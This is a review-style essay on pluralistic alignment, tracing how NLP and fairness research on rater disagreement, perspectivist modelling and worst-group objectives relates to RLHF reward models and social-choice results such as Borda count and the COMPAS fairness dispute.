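| Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) | First held in Paris, February 2025 | Part of the name |
| Pluralistic Alignment, second workshop | ICML, Seoul, 11 July 2026 | The call invites safety researchers |
| PANDORA | EMNLP, Budapest, October 2026 | The call invites alignment researchers but doesn't mention safety |
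| PlurVA-LLM | AACL, southern China, November 2026 | The call invites safety researchers |

The events with the broadest subjects have the clearest links to safety. Heitzig's *Save the date 19+20 October* (2024) announced the workshop on social choice as part of an existing series. NeurIPS's *Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR)* (2024) lists Krueger and the NLP researcher Maarten Sap among the organisers. IASEAI is a shared peer-reviewed venue for safety and ethics researchers, and Roytburg and Miller published their study of the divide there.

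The workshops on pluralism draw more heavily on NLP and human-computer interaction. Sap was also one of the nine organisers of the *Pluralistic Alignment Workshop* at NeurIPS 2024, and Mitchell Gordon was another. Between them, they had led three of the five works on rater disagreement missing from the 2022 reference lists. The workshop took place on the same day as SoLaR, so people interested in both had to divide their time.

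However, the first workshop also drew researchers from outside NLP. Its papers included one by Boldi, Ding and colleagues on learning from preferences with hidden context, a problem that came from alignment research. Two organisers, Mikhail Terekhov and Caglar Gulcehre, later co-wrote a paper on AI control, which is about limiting the damage an untrustworthy model can do. The invited speakers included Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who has criticised the focus on existential threats.

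The second workshop, ICML's *Pluralistic Alignment*, lists nine organisers, all from universities and four of them from the University of Washington. Neither Terekhov nor Gulcehre is among them. One speaker was Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who has studied the divide between safety and ethics, and a Google DeepMind researcher was due to join the panel. AI safety experts are invited to take part, but most of the suggested topics, such as annotation disagreement, hate speech and surveys of human values, are familiar from NLP and fairness research. Neither deception nor the supervision of models more capable than people is on the list.

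The PANDORA workshop is even closer to existing NLP research. The first topic in its *Call for Papers* is human label variation and perspectivist NLP, and the organisers describe the problem much as Plank did. They add questions from alignment, including when a model should defer, abstain or give several answers. They also hope to develop a reporting checklist that would cover preference data. If companies adopted the checklist, it could bring NLP's standards for documenting disagreement into RLHF.

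The eight organisers of PlurVA-LLM, all from universities, complain in ACL's *The First Workshop on Pluralistic Value Alignment of LLMs* that existing research has concentrated on generic safety or a single core value. The workshop's announcement describes a competition that tests whether models can judge dilemmas by local standards in China, Indonesia and Sri Lanka. One part uses Pancasila, the five founding principles of the Indonesian state. Another tests whether a model aligned with one country's values can adapt to another's. Cross-cultural NLP researchers could have set much the same task without using the word "alignment".

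The workshops on pluralism have mainly brought researchers from NLP and neighbouring fields into alignment research, with fewer people coming from organisations that specialise in AI safety. But a call for papers only shows whom the organisers hoped to attract, and safety researchers can attend without appearing on any list. The ICML workshop made taking part easy by keeping its papers "non-archival", so authors could still publish them elsewhere. The final versions may then appear in the separate venues where each community already publishes, though, which limits the exchange between them.

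## Disagreement among human raters, studied twice

A toxicity detector and a reward model both learn from people's judgments of text, so their developers must decide what to do when raters disagree. NLP and fairness researchers had worked on this problem for about a decade before alignment researchers looked closely at the disagreements in their own data.

### How a majority vote can overrule a group

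Suppose 100 people rate a message, 80 from group X and 20 from group Y, and 8 people in X and 18 in Y find it offensive. A majority vote labels the message harmless because only 26 of the 100 raters objected, even though 90% of group Y found it offensive.

Adding raters from the same population makes this worse. A single rater picked at random would call the message offensive 26% of the time. With five raters and a majority vote, the chance of that label falls to about 11%, and with 100 raters it is practically zero. Across thousands of similar messages, labels from single raters would still show that some people object, while majority votes among many raters would remove nearly all of that evidence.

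Statistical alternatives to voting can have the same effect. Xu and Jurgens describe a family of methods, going back to a 1979 paper by Dawid and Skene, that assume every item has one true label and estimate how often each rater gets it wrong. Members of Y would differ from most other raters on many messages like this one, so these methods would probably treat their objections as unreliable and give them less weight. Munir and colleagues criticise such methods for treating pluralism as error.

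The vote is still defensible if the 26 objections are mistakes, or if the developer only wants to know what most people think. NLP researchers used several kinds of data to test whether disagreements are mostly mistakes.

### Evidence that disagreement carries information

Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, drew on experiments in which crowd workers read medical sentences and chose the relation between two highlighted terms, such as "treats" or "causes". The workers all agreed about a sentence that called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. They disagreed about one that only implied that antibiotics treat typhus, by describing the use of DDT against the insects that carry the disease when antibiotics were in short supply. Their disagreement showed that the second sentence was vague, which a single label would have hidden.

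In most projects at the time, the great majority of examples, often more than 90%, were each labelled by only one person. Aroyo and Welty found that the pattern of answers only settled with 15 to 20 workers per sentence. Even medical specialists agreed with each other on just 30% of the sentences. The article also claims that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative", which goes well beyond this evidence, because a vague sentence can lack a single correct reading even if most sentences have one.

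Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested the noise explanation more directly. They showed raters two sentences and asked how likely the second was to be true if the first was. They took 500 pairs from five existing datasets, had 50 people rate each pair on a sliding scale, and removed raters whose answers consistently disagreed with everyone else's. This left 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

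If disagreement is only noise, the ratings of a sentence pair should scatter around one point, but if people read the sentences in two ways, the ratings should form two clusters that reappear with new raters. To test this, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski held out ten ratings per pair, fitted two models to the rest, one with a single cluster and one that allowed several, and checked which better predicted the ten. About 20% of the pairs had a substantial second cluster, and the extra clusters generally fit the held-out ratings too. For one pair, raters disagreed about whether swatting something necessarily means hitting it with force. Most pairs did show a consensus, so a single label is reasonable for them but misleading for a sizeable minority.

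In a further experiment, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that raters disagreed more when given more context, which suggests that the disagreement does not arise because raters imagine different contexts. The variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 with single words to 0.41 with whole sentences and 0.56 with a full paragraph. Longer texts are more tiring to judge, which may explain part of the increase. But tired raters should produce scattered answers, not separate clusters, and the evidence for separate clusters was also stronger with sentences and paragraphs than with single words.

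Neither of these studies was about values. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) came closer, with two online studies of raters' identities and beliefs. More conservative raters, and those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic and more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. This is good evidence that disagreement about toxicity isn't random. Because one of the perspectives in the data is racist, the finding is also awkward for anyone who wants a model to preserve them all.

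### Models that predict each rater

If individual judgments follow a pattern, a model can learn it. Davani and colleagues (2022), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, point out that a majority vote can destroy such patterns. Two nearly identical comments may get opposite labels because different raters judged them, even though every rater was consistent. Davani and colleagues instead trained a model with a shared part that reads the text and a separate output for each rater. A developer can still take a majority vote among the predicted judgments, but the model will also have learned from the raters who disagreed with the majority.

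Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, let the developer choose who votes. The developer allocates seats on an imaginary jury to raters with certain characteristics. The system then repeatedly draws jurors who fit, predicts how each would judge the text, and combines the results into a verdict. In the example above, if a share y of the seats goes to group Y, the expected share of jurors who object is

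0.1(1 − y) + 0.9y = 0.1 + 0.8y.

The jury finds the message offensive only when members of Y hold more than half the seats. A jury that mirrors the population gives Y 20% of the seats, so it finds the message harmless. The method forces the developer to decide openly whose judgment counts, but the developer still needs a reason for the decision. One reason to favor Y might be that the message insults that group.

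Research of this kind, along with Plank's work on human label variation, became known as perspectivism. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) reviewed its assumptions in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* and reported that most perspectivist researchers still graded their models against majority labels, partly because a model usually has to give one output and nobody had a better way to score it.

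They also warn against assuming that demographic groups explain most disagreement. In one study of hate speech, raters' social media use and opinions about online toxicity helped a lot in predicting their ratings. Race also helped, but gender and education didn't. Groups X and Y in a real dataset may therefore be people who share an experience or an opinion, which a demographic questionnaire would miss.

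### How often do people disagree about a chatbot's answers?

Early preference data contained so little disagreement that alignment researchers could hardly study it. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) write in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* that the major preference datasets, including those of Ouyang and colleagues and Bai and colleagues, either had one rater per item or merged several judgments into one label.

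In *Diverging Preferences* (2025, first posted online in 2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined two datasets with several judgments per item. In MultiPref, four raters compared the two answers in each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers inferred preferences for about 12,000 pairs from the score differences. The researchers counted a pair as contested if raters favoured different answers and at least one had more than a slight preference.

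By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were contested. Some raters strongly preferred one answer while others strongly preferred the other in 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

Raters seem to disagree about as much over preference data as over the datasets that NLP researchers use as standard examples of subjectivity. Cohen's kappa was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports 0.27 for GoEmotions, a dataset on emotions, and 0.46 for HateXplain, on hate speech. The comparison is rough, because the tasks use different scales and Zhang and colleagues used a version of kappa that penalises small disagreements less.

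### Taste, values and error

Zhang and colleagues read samples of contested pairs and sorted the likely causes of disagreement into ten categories. A pair could fall into several categories, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
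| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical depth | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| What the model is capable of | 4% | 4% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

The most common cause of disagreement was length, and only the categories for safety and refusals clearly involve moral values. Those two categories were almost absent from HelpSteer2, while MultiPref includes prompts from an Anthropic dataset designed to provoke harmful answers. So the study mainly shows that people want different things from a chatbot. It is weaker evidence that they judge its answers by different moral values, although researchers often cite it in discussions of value pluralism.

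Errors played a part in only 14% and 24% of the contested pairs, and Xu, Santosh and Plank conclude that less than a quarter of the disagreement is "pure annotation error". This seems to misread the error category, which covers errors in the chatbot's answers, such as a false statement that one rater missed or cared less about. There is no category for raters who clicked the wrong button or skimmed the text. The researchers also inferred the causes from the answers without asking the raters. Two answers nearly always differ in length or format, so a legitimate reason for disagreement is easy to find.

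Carelessness could account for more of the disagreement than the table suggests. Suppose all four raters prefer the same answer, but each picks the other by mistake 10% of the time. They then won't all agree on 1 − 0.9⁴ − 0.1⁴, or about 34%, of the pairs, not far below the 39% for MultiPref. An error rate of 10% is quite possible, since Xu and Jurgens cite a study in which raters gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four NLP tasks.

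This calculation shows only that the frequency of disagreements in MultiPref can't settle whether they are mistakes. The test from 2019 could have helped, but it needs dozens of ratings per item, and MultiPref has four. A test that needs fewer ratings per item would be to check whether individual raters consistently prefer, say, shorter answers. MultiPref's 189 raters labelled an average of about 225 examples each, which is probably enough to reveal such habits.

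### How reward models treat contested answers

A reward model that understood disagreement would give two answers very different scores when raters agree on the better one, and similar scores when they don't. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models do this poorly. They trained one model on merged HelpSteer2 scores and measured the average gap between its scores for the two answers:

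| Type of pair | Average gap |
| --- | --- |
| Raters agreed on the better answer | 1.57 |
| Raters agreed on a tie | 0.86 |
| Contested | 1.22 |
| Strongly contested | 1.34 |

Zhang and colleagues describe the gaps for contested pairs as similar to those for agreed preferences. This slightly overstates the similarity for contested pairs in general, whose gap of 1.22 is about midway between the figures for agreement and for ties. But the gap is larger when raters strongly disagree, the opposite of what a developer would want.

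They also tested whether reward models could tell contested pairs from agreed ones. The measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a random contested pair as more contested than a random agreed pair, so random guessing scores 0.5. Standard models scored between 0.40 and 0.49. Training on every individual judgment instead of the merged labels made little difference, because these models still give each answer only one score.

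The proposed remedy is a reward model that gives each answer a mean score and a variance, so the difference between two answers' scores is a random quantity. Differences above 1.5 count as a strong preference for answer A, and those below −1.5 as a strong preference for answer B. Suppose the mean difference is 0.5 in favour of A. If the standard deviation is also 0.5, the model predicts that about 2% of raters will strongly prefer A and practically none will strongly prefer B. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts 31% for A and 16% for B. A standard reward model can't distinguish these two cases.

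This raised the AUROC to 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and the model predicted which answer people preferred as well as before. Another version, which predicts how many raters will give each score from 1 to 5, reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. These improvements are modest, since about a third of the time even the best version ranks a pair that raters agreed on as more contested than one they disagreed on.

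Evaluations of finished models also hide disagreement, because many developers use another language model as the judge. On MultiPref, such a judge picked a winner in 73.1% of the pairs on which people agreed and in 73.8% of the contested ones. Zhang and colleagues then used their own method to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark built from real users' requests. On 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and WildBench's judge always preferred the answer that complied. A model designed to refuse whenever a reasonable person might find a request unsafe would lose points for refusing, even though some human raters would have approved.

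### A borrowed idea applied to new data

Zhang and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, their paper is "the first study on diverging preferences on general human preferences". NLP researchers had known about disagreement among raters for years, but the claim is limited to preferences between chatbot answers. The next sentences discuss earlier research on disagreement in other domains, citing Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, Sap and colleagues, and an NLP competition on learning from disagreement. One co-author, Valentina Pyatkin, had already published on disagreement among raters in an NLP task.

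*Diverging Preferences* credits NLP research for the idea that disagreement carries information, and its analysis of preference data was new. Ouyang and colleagues had already reported how often their raters agreed, but they hadn't studied why raters disagreed.

Zhang and colleagues give less complete credit for the method. They took the model with means and variances from Siththaranjan and colleagues' 2023 paper on hidden context, which they cite and compare their results with. The version that predicts the whole spread of scores closely resembles training on "soft labels", which NLP researchers were doing by 2021. They don't cite the main paper on this, by Fornaciari and colleagues, or the work of Davani and Gordon on modelling individual raters. But fitting a model to a distribution is a standard technique that they could have learned almost anywhere, so it would be harsh to call this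 a rediscovery.

### Judgments that nobody can recover

The study was only possible because someone had kept the individual judgments. The original release of HelpSteer2 contained average scores, and its creators had removed items with high disagreement, leaving about 10,000 of the 12,000 pairs. Most of the disagreement was therefore missing from the dataset. Zhang and colleagues later released the individual ratings with help from the dataset's creators, one of whom, Zhilin Wang, is a co-author. Xu, Santosh and Plank want other projects to release individual ratings too.

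An average can't be undone if nobody kept the ratings behind it. Five raters who all give an answer a 3 produce the same average as five who give it 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5. In the example of the offensive message, what a later researcher can find out depends on what the project kept:

| Record | What it reveals |
| --- | --- |
| Majority label | The message counts as harmless |
| Number of votes on each side | 26 of 100 people objected |
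| Each vote with an anonymous rater number | Whether the same people object to similar messages |
| Each vote with the rater's background | 18 of the 20 people in group Y objected |

Collecting the judgments again wouldn't recover the old ones either, because the raters would be different people and opinions change. Aroyo and Welty give the example of Osama bin Laden, whom raters might have labelled a hero in the 1990s and a terrorist after 2001.

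It is uncertain how much of this loss came from the separation between the communities. NLP researchers had called for releasing individual labels by 2021, a year before the InstructGPT paper. But Ouyang and colleagues used one rater per comparison to save money, and knowing the NLP research better would not have made raters cheaper. The advice would have helped more with record-keeping, since an anonymous rater number costs almost nothing to record. Even with one judgment per comparison, it lets researchers look for patterns in each rater's preferences.

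Information about raters' backgrounds is harder to justify in every case. Fleisig and colleagues note that richer records threaten the privacy of group members, and that asking minorities for their opinions burdens them, while the resulting system may not benefit them enough to make up for it. However, developers could describe their raters as a group without identifying anyone, and most no longer do even that. Xu, Santosh and Plank cite a 2025 analysis by Chalkidis, who found that reports on major models contained almost no information about raters' backgrounds or training after 2022. Some research datasets, such as DICES and PRISM, do record raters' backgrounds.

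### Some disagreement is error, and systems must often choose

One good argument for merging labels is that some dissenting labels are errors, and Plank grants that these are hard to tell from real variation. Xu, Santosh and Plank cite work that tried to tell the two apart by collecting raters' reasons for their labels, which helped but did not fully solve the problem. Fleisig and colleagues recommend including a few items with an obvious answer as another check. A rater who fails these is probably careless, but if a rater passes them and still objects to the message in the example, the objection is probably sincere.

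Aroyo and Welty treated workers as unreliable if they consistently disagreed with the crowd and didn't generally agree with any other worker. The 18 objectors in group Y would pass this check because they agree with each other. But a lone member of Y among 19 members of X might fail, so even this check needs several raters from each group.

Raters can also give the same answer without holding the same view. Munir and colleagues report that poorly paid workers often give the answer they think the client wants, because unusual answers can cost them money. A project that rewards agreement may therefore increase it without improving the labels.

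The other reply is that a system often has to choose. A moderator must either remove a comment or leave it up, even when raters disagree. Xu, Santosh and Plank accept this and compare it to a court, which issues one binding ruling but publishes the dissenting opinions. The comparison works well for datasets, because a developer who records every vote can act on the majority's and still change the rule later, which isn't possible if only the majority's was recorded. A chatbot also has options that a moderator lacks, such as asking what the user means or presenting more than one view.

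Researchers who want to keep disagreement differ about why. Xu, Santosh and Plank call it an end in itself (*Selbstzweck*) because it embodies human pluralism. In *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) value it mainly for what people can learn from it, and stress that not all disagreement improves the result. They argue that disagreement can be useful even in tasks with an objective answer, and that belonging to a marginalised group doesn't by itself give someone the relevant insight.

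Fazelpour and Fleisher's position seems easier to defend. Many of the disagreements in preference data are about length and formatting, which a settings menu could resolve, and it's hard to see why anyone should preserve them for their own sake. Fazelpour and Fleisher also treat labelling and alignment as parts of one process, and give examples from both literatures.

### Shared methods in 2026

By 2026, some researchers were using the same methods on both kinds of data. Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, group judgments by the values behind them and train one model to make a separate prediction for each group. They tested it on toxic conversations, offensive posts and pairs of chatbot answers, and it outperformed models that ignore such groups. The groups can come from raters' written reasons, their backgrounds or an expert-written list of values. For preference data,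 they mention helpfulness and harmlessness as examples of such values. One person can apply these criteria on different occasions, so a model that separates them doesn't necessarily separate people who disagree.

In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested whether models of individual raters work equally well for everyone. They ran 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets and gave each rater a disagreement score, the average share of other raters who gave a different answer to the same text. In the example above, a member of Y who objects disagrees with 74 of the other 99 people, so their score on that message is 0.75. A member of X who doesn't object disagrees with 26 and scores 0.26.

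The algorithms made larger errors for people with higher scores, and the amount of data a person had supplied had no significant effect. If this carries over to chatbots, a system designed to respect everyone's values could still serve people with unusual opinions worst. But careless raters also disagree with others, and no algorithm can predict random answers, so part of the effect may be noise. The regression didn't separate careless raters from sincere dissenters.

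Lowmanstone and colleagues name alignment researchers as the first audience for their results, take their concern about unequal performance from fairness research, and classify perspectivist algorithms as a form of steerable pluralism. They also relied on records that earlier projects had kept. Twelve of their 16 families of datasets appear in a public list that grew out of Plank's 2022 paper, and one of the datasets comes from Sap and colleagues' study of raters' attitudes.

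## Formal results on combining conflicting preferences

A developer who keeps every rater's judgments still has to train a single model on them. Mathematical results published since 2023 describe what this training does when people's preferences conflict. Several resemble earlier work in NLP, fairness research or economics, though not all of them make the same claim.

### Averaging over hidden differences

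Training a reward model usually means adjusting its scores until the Bradley–Terry formula predicts the recorded choices as well as possible. This assumes that all raters share the same preferences and that their choices differ only through random noise. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) works out what happens when raters' preferences differ and the reward model has no information about which rater made each choice.

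They proved that the scores then rank answers by **Borda count**, a voting rule named after an eighteenth-century French mathematician. Each voter gives an answer one point for every other answer they rank below it. If p(a, b) is the share of people who prefer a to b, the average points for a are

BC(a) = Σ p(a, b), summed over all other answers b,

and the reward model scores a above b exactly when BC(a) > BC(b).

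Suppose 60 people rank three answers A, B, C, and 40 people rank them B, C, A.

| Voters | Ranking | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | A, B, C | 120 | 60 | 0 |
| 40 | B, C, A | 0 | 80 | 40 |
| Total | | 120 | 140 | 40 |

Suppose 60% of people prefer A to both B and C, but B wins more comparisons in total because everyone prefers it to C. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to these preferences gives scores of about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. The reward model then predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, when only 40% do. The best fit must match each answer's total number of wins, but it can be wrong about every pair. Here it underestimates how often B beats C (82% instead of 100%) and compensates by overestimating how often B beats A.

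B may be a sensible compromise, since nobody ranks it last, while 40 people rank A last. But this outcome shows that the common complaint that RLHF follows the majority is too simple. Borda count and majority vote always agree when there are two answers, but they can differ when there are three or more.

The theorem also assumes that raters see every pair of answers equally often. In the example, A and B tie if raters compare them twice as often as they compare either with C, and A wins if the ratio is any higher. Developers usually take the answers from a model they are training, so some pairs come up far more than others. The choice of answers to compare can therefore change whose preferences win, even if no rater changes their mind.

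Raters can also gain by lying. If the 60 people who like A pretended to prefer C to B, A would win with 120 points, against 100 for C and 80 for B. A single rater could hardly plan this without knowing how others would answer, but an organised group might.

### What comparisons leave out

A comparison records which answer a person prefers but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose these users make up 80% of the total, and including the information makes each of them worse off by 1 unit but every other user better off by 10. The average benefit is 1.2 units per user, yet four in five comparisons favour answers without the information, so the reward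 model learns to score those answers higher.

If the low-income students gained only 2 units, the average would be −0.4, and leaving the information out would be right by that standard. The comparisons would be the same in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that, for this reason, no training method can always recover average benefit from such comparisons, however many it gets. The ranking does match average benefit in the special case where hidden differences affect all answers in the same random way. Siththaranjan and colleagues don't recommend always favouring the people with the strongest feelings, since those people may want something dangerous.

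Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) refined this result in *The Distortion of AI Alignment*. They modeled each person's preferences with a separate Bradley–Terry model and compared the average benefit from a trained chatbot with the best achievable average. In the worst case, standard RLHF fell much further short of that best average than Nash learning from human feedback, which doesn't score answers but looks for a model whose answers people prefer to those of any rival model. In the example with three answers, Nash learning would choose A. It fixes the oddities of Borda count but doesn't protect a minority that has more at stake, so in the Pell Grant case it would still favor the high-income majority.

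Siththaranjan and colleagues also introduced the reward model that Zhang and colleagues later borrowed, which gives each answer a range of scores. They tested it on Anthropic's comparisons of chatbot answers, half of which judged helpfulness and half harmlessness. A standard reward model trained on both halves scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of "jailbreak" prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. The best version of the new model cut this to 13% when it used a pessimistic score near the bottom of each answer's range, and accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. Without the pessimistic scoring, the same model scored the harmful answer higher 32% of the time, more often than the standard model. The improvement therefore depends on scoring contested answers cautiously as well as detecting them. The hidden difference in this test was between two sets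 of instructions, so the test is weak evidence about raters who hold different values.

NLP researchers had already shown by experiment that merging labels hides consistent minority judgments, and that a model can predict individual raters instead. But they mostly used labels such as "toxic" or "not toxic", and with two options Borda count and majority vote pick the same winner. The 2023 theorem is therefore a different claim that only resembles the work of Davani, Gordon and their colleagues. Siththaranjan and colleagues cite neither group, but they do cite two other NLP papers on rater disagreement, one by Fleisig and colleagues. For the mathematics, they credit Rajkumar and Agarwal (2014), who had found similar links between preference learning and Borda count without considering hidden differences. Here they borrowed openly, but from research on ranking methods, which belongs to none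 of the three communities.

### Protecting the worst-off group

If averaging can sacrifice a group, a developer can instead train for whichever group does worst. Let θ stand for the model's settings, P_g for the data from group g, and ℓ for the loss, a measure of the model's error. The objective is

min over θ of [ max over g of E_g ℓ(θ; x, y) ],

where E_g is the average over examples (x, y) from P_g. In words, find the group with the highest average loss, and choose the settings that make this loss as low as possible.

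Suppose 80% of users want answers of 300 words and 20% want 100 words, and a user's loss is the square of the difference between the length they want and the length they get. Minimising the average loss gives answers of 260 words, with a loss of 25,600 for the minority and 1,600 for the majority. Minimising the worst group's loss gives answers of 200 words, with a loss of 10,000 for both groups. This helps the minority but raises the average loss from 6,400 to 10,000. The second solution doesn't depend on group size, so answers would still be 200 words if the minority were only 1% of users.

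In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018), Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues took this aim from Rawls, who argued that a just society makes its worst-off group as well off as possible. They worried about systems such as speech recognisers that misunderstand minority accents. Speakers with those accents stop using the system, so the next version has less of their speech to learn from and the errors get worse.

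Online services often don't know which group a user belongs to, so Hashimoto and colleagues couldn't calculate each group's loss. Their method instead minimizes the loss under the worst reweighting of the data, within limits wide enough to cover any group above a chosen minimum size. In practice, this means training only on examples with large losses and giving the largest the most weight. They tested it on an autocomplete system by having 1,000 crowd workers retype tweets and rate the suggestions. Among workers given tweets in African American English, the minority variety, median satisfaction rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share willing to keep using the system rose from 70% to 85%. But because the researchers had assigned the tweets, these workers didn't necessarily speak that variety themselves.

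Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, assumed that developers do know the groups, and found that the worst-group objective may achieve nothing on its own. A large neural network can fit its training data almost perfectly, so no group does much worse than the others on that data. In one test, networks judged whether celebrities in photographs had blond hair. Ordinary training and the worst-group objective both got only 41% right on new photographs from the hardest group. When the researchers added a strong penalty that stopped the network from memorising its data, accuracy on that group was 87% with the worst-group objective and 38% with ordinary training. Average accuracy was only about two points lower with the worst-group objective (93.5% against 95.8%).

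That sacrifice can be small because hair colour has a right answer, so a better network can serve every group at once. But no chatbot can write a reply that is both 300 and 100 words long.

### The same objective in RLHF

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, applied the idea to human preferences. Let r_u be a reward model for group u and π the chatbot. Their objective is

max over π of [ min over u of E r_u(x, y) ] − β · KL(π, π_ref),

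where y is the chatbot's answer to prompt x, and the last term is RLHF's usual penalty for drifting too far from the starting model π_ref. Apart from this penalty, it is the earlier objective with rewards in place of losses.

They also proved what they call an impossibility result. A single reward model learns the weighted average of the groups' preferences, so it suits a group less well when the group is smaller or its preferences are more distinctive. Their lower bound on the shortfall is proportional to ε(1 − η), where η is the group's share of the data and ε measures how distinctive its preferences are. The outline of the proof seems to support only a bound proportional to the square of this product, which is smaller. But no single chatbot can be best for groups that want opposite things, including the one their own method produces, which distributes the shortfall differently among the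 groups but does not remove it.

Their clearest evidence comes from users simulated by GPT-4. When two groups were equally large, a single reward model predicted their preferences with 67% and 70% accuracy. When one group was ten times as large as the other, accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority. Random guessing would give 50%, so the model had learned to favour what the minority disliked.

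The main addition to the earlier work is a way to find hidden groups of raters. The algorithm assigns each rater to whichever of several reward models best predicts their choices, retrains each model on the choices of the raters assigned to it, and repeats. It sorted all the simulated users correctly within four rounds. Training then improves the chatbot for whichever group currently gets the lowest reward.

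The evidence that this resolves conflicts is weaker. In one experiment, 80% of the preferences were for positive film reviews and 20% for short ones. Each group cared little about what the other wanted, so a short, positive review satisfied both. A larger experiment used groups with contrasting preferences, but GPT-4 judged the results on only 50 prompts, so differences of a few percentage points could be due to chance.

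Ramesh, Hu and colleagues built the objective into a method that trains the chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model (*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, 2024). Each group has a weight that rises when the chatbot does badly on that group's examples. They proved that this process converges for a simple class of models and included a setting that balances the worst group's performance against the average.

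The researchers tested the method with survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, and the worst-served country did better than under the standard method. But the prompt includes the user's group, so the chatbot can give Japanese and Egyptian users different answers and doesn't have to find a compromise between them. The method mainly prevents the chatbot from learning one country's preferences less well than another's. The researchers also treated each country's most popular answer as correct, which is a majority vote within the country.

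### Who credited whom for the worst-group objective

Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their objective draws on earlier work on worst-group training, including the 2019 study by Sagawa and colleagues. They say their method differs by building group robustness directly into training, without a reward model. They don't cite the 2018 paper by Hashimoto and colleagues, though Hashimoto also co-wrote the 2019 study. Their claim to be the first to focus on group robustness in "RLHF preference optimization" holds only for methods without a separate reward model, because *MaxMin-RLHF*, which they cite, had appeared three months earlier.

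Chakraborty and colleagues cite neither the 2018 nor the 2019 paper, and they credit the economist Amartya Sen for the principle of helping the worst-off. Their use of the objective fits the definition of a rediscovery, though their bound and treatment of hidden groups in RLHF go beyond the earlier work. They may have reached the objective without drawing on machine learning research, since economists and philosophers had discussed the principle for decades.

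The gap is odd because they cite widely on rater disagreement, including Aroyo and Welty, Sap and colleagues' study of raters' attitudes, and *Whose Ground Truth?*. They even cite two other papers that Hashimoto co-wrote. But they missed fairness research on optimisation, which is closer to their own methods than the NLP papers are. The earlier work also had a connection to AI safety, since Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, paid for the 2018 study.

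The missing papers contain two warnings that would have been useful. Hashimoto and colleagues point out that bad data can look like a minority. If careless or malicious raters end up in a group of their own, a worst-group objective will give the most weight to their ratings. Sagawa and colleagues show that accuracy for small groups can drop sharply on new data. In their bird photographs, accuracy fell by 15.4 percentage points between training and test data for the smallest group, which had 56 training examples, and by 1.0 point for the largest. A group may therefore seem worst off only because it has the least data. Wu and Bodhwani make a related point about pluralistic alignment, where finer groups contain fewer respondents.

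### When measures of fairness conflict

Other results prove that no method can satisfy every reasonable demand. The best-known result of this kind in fairness research came from a dispute about COMPAS, a score that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. In May 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white defendants. The company that developed COMPAS replied that a high-risk label was about equally reliable for both groups.

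Both claims can be true. Suppose 500 of 1,000 people in one group will reoffend, and 200 of 1,000 in another. In each group, a test flags 60% of the people who will reoffend, and 75% of the people it flags do reoffend.

| | First group | Second group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Future offenders | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 120 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| People who will not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
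| Share of these wrongly flagged | 20% | 5% |

Innocent people in the first group are four times as likely to be flagged, although the test is equally reliable and equally sensitive for both groups. Chouldechova (2017) derived the general relation in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*. If p is the rate of reoffending, v the share of flagged people who reoffend and s the share of future offenders flagged, then the share of innocent people flagged is

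[p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) / v] × s.

When groups differ in the share of people who go on to offend, a test cannot have the same precision, sensitivity and false positive rate for each group unless it makes no false accusations or flags no future offenders.

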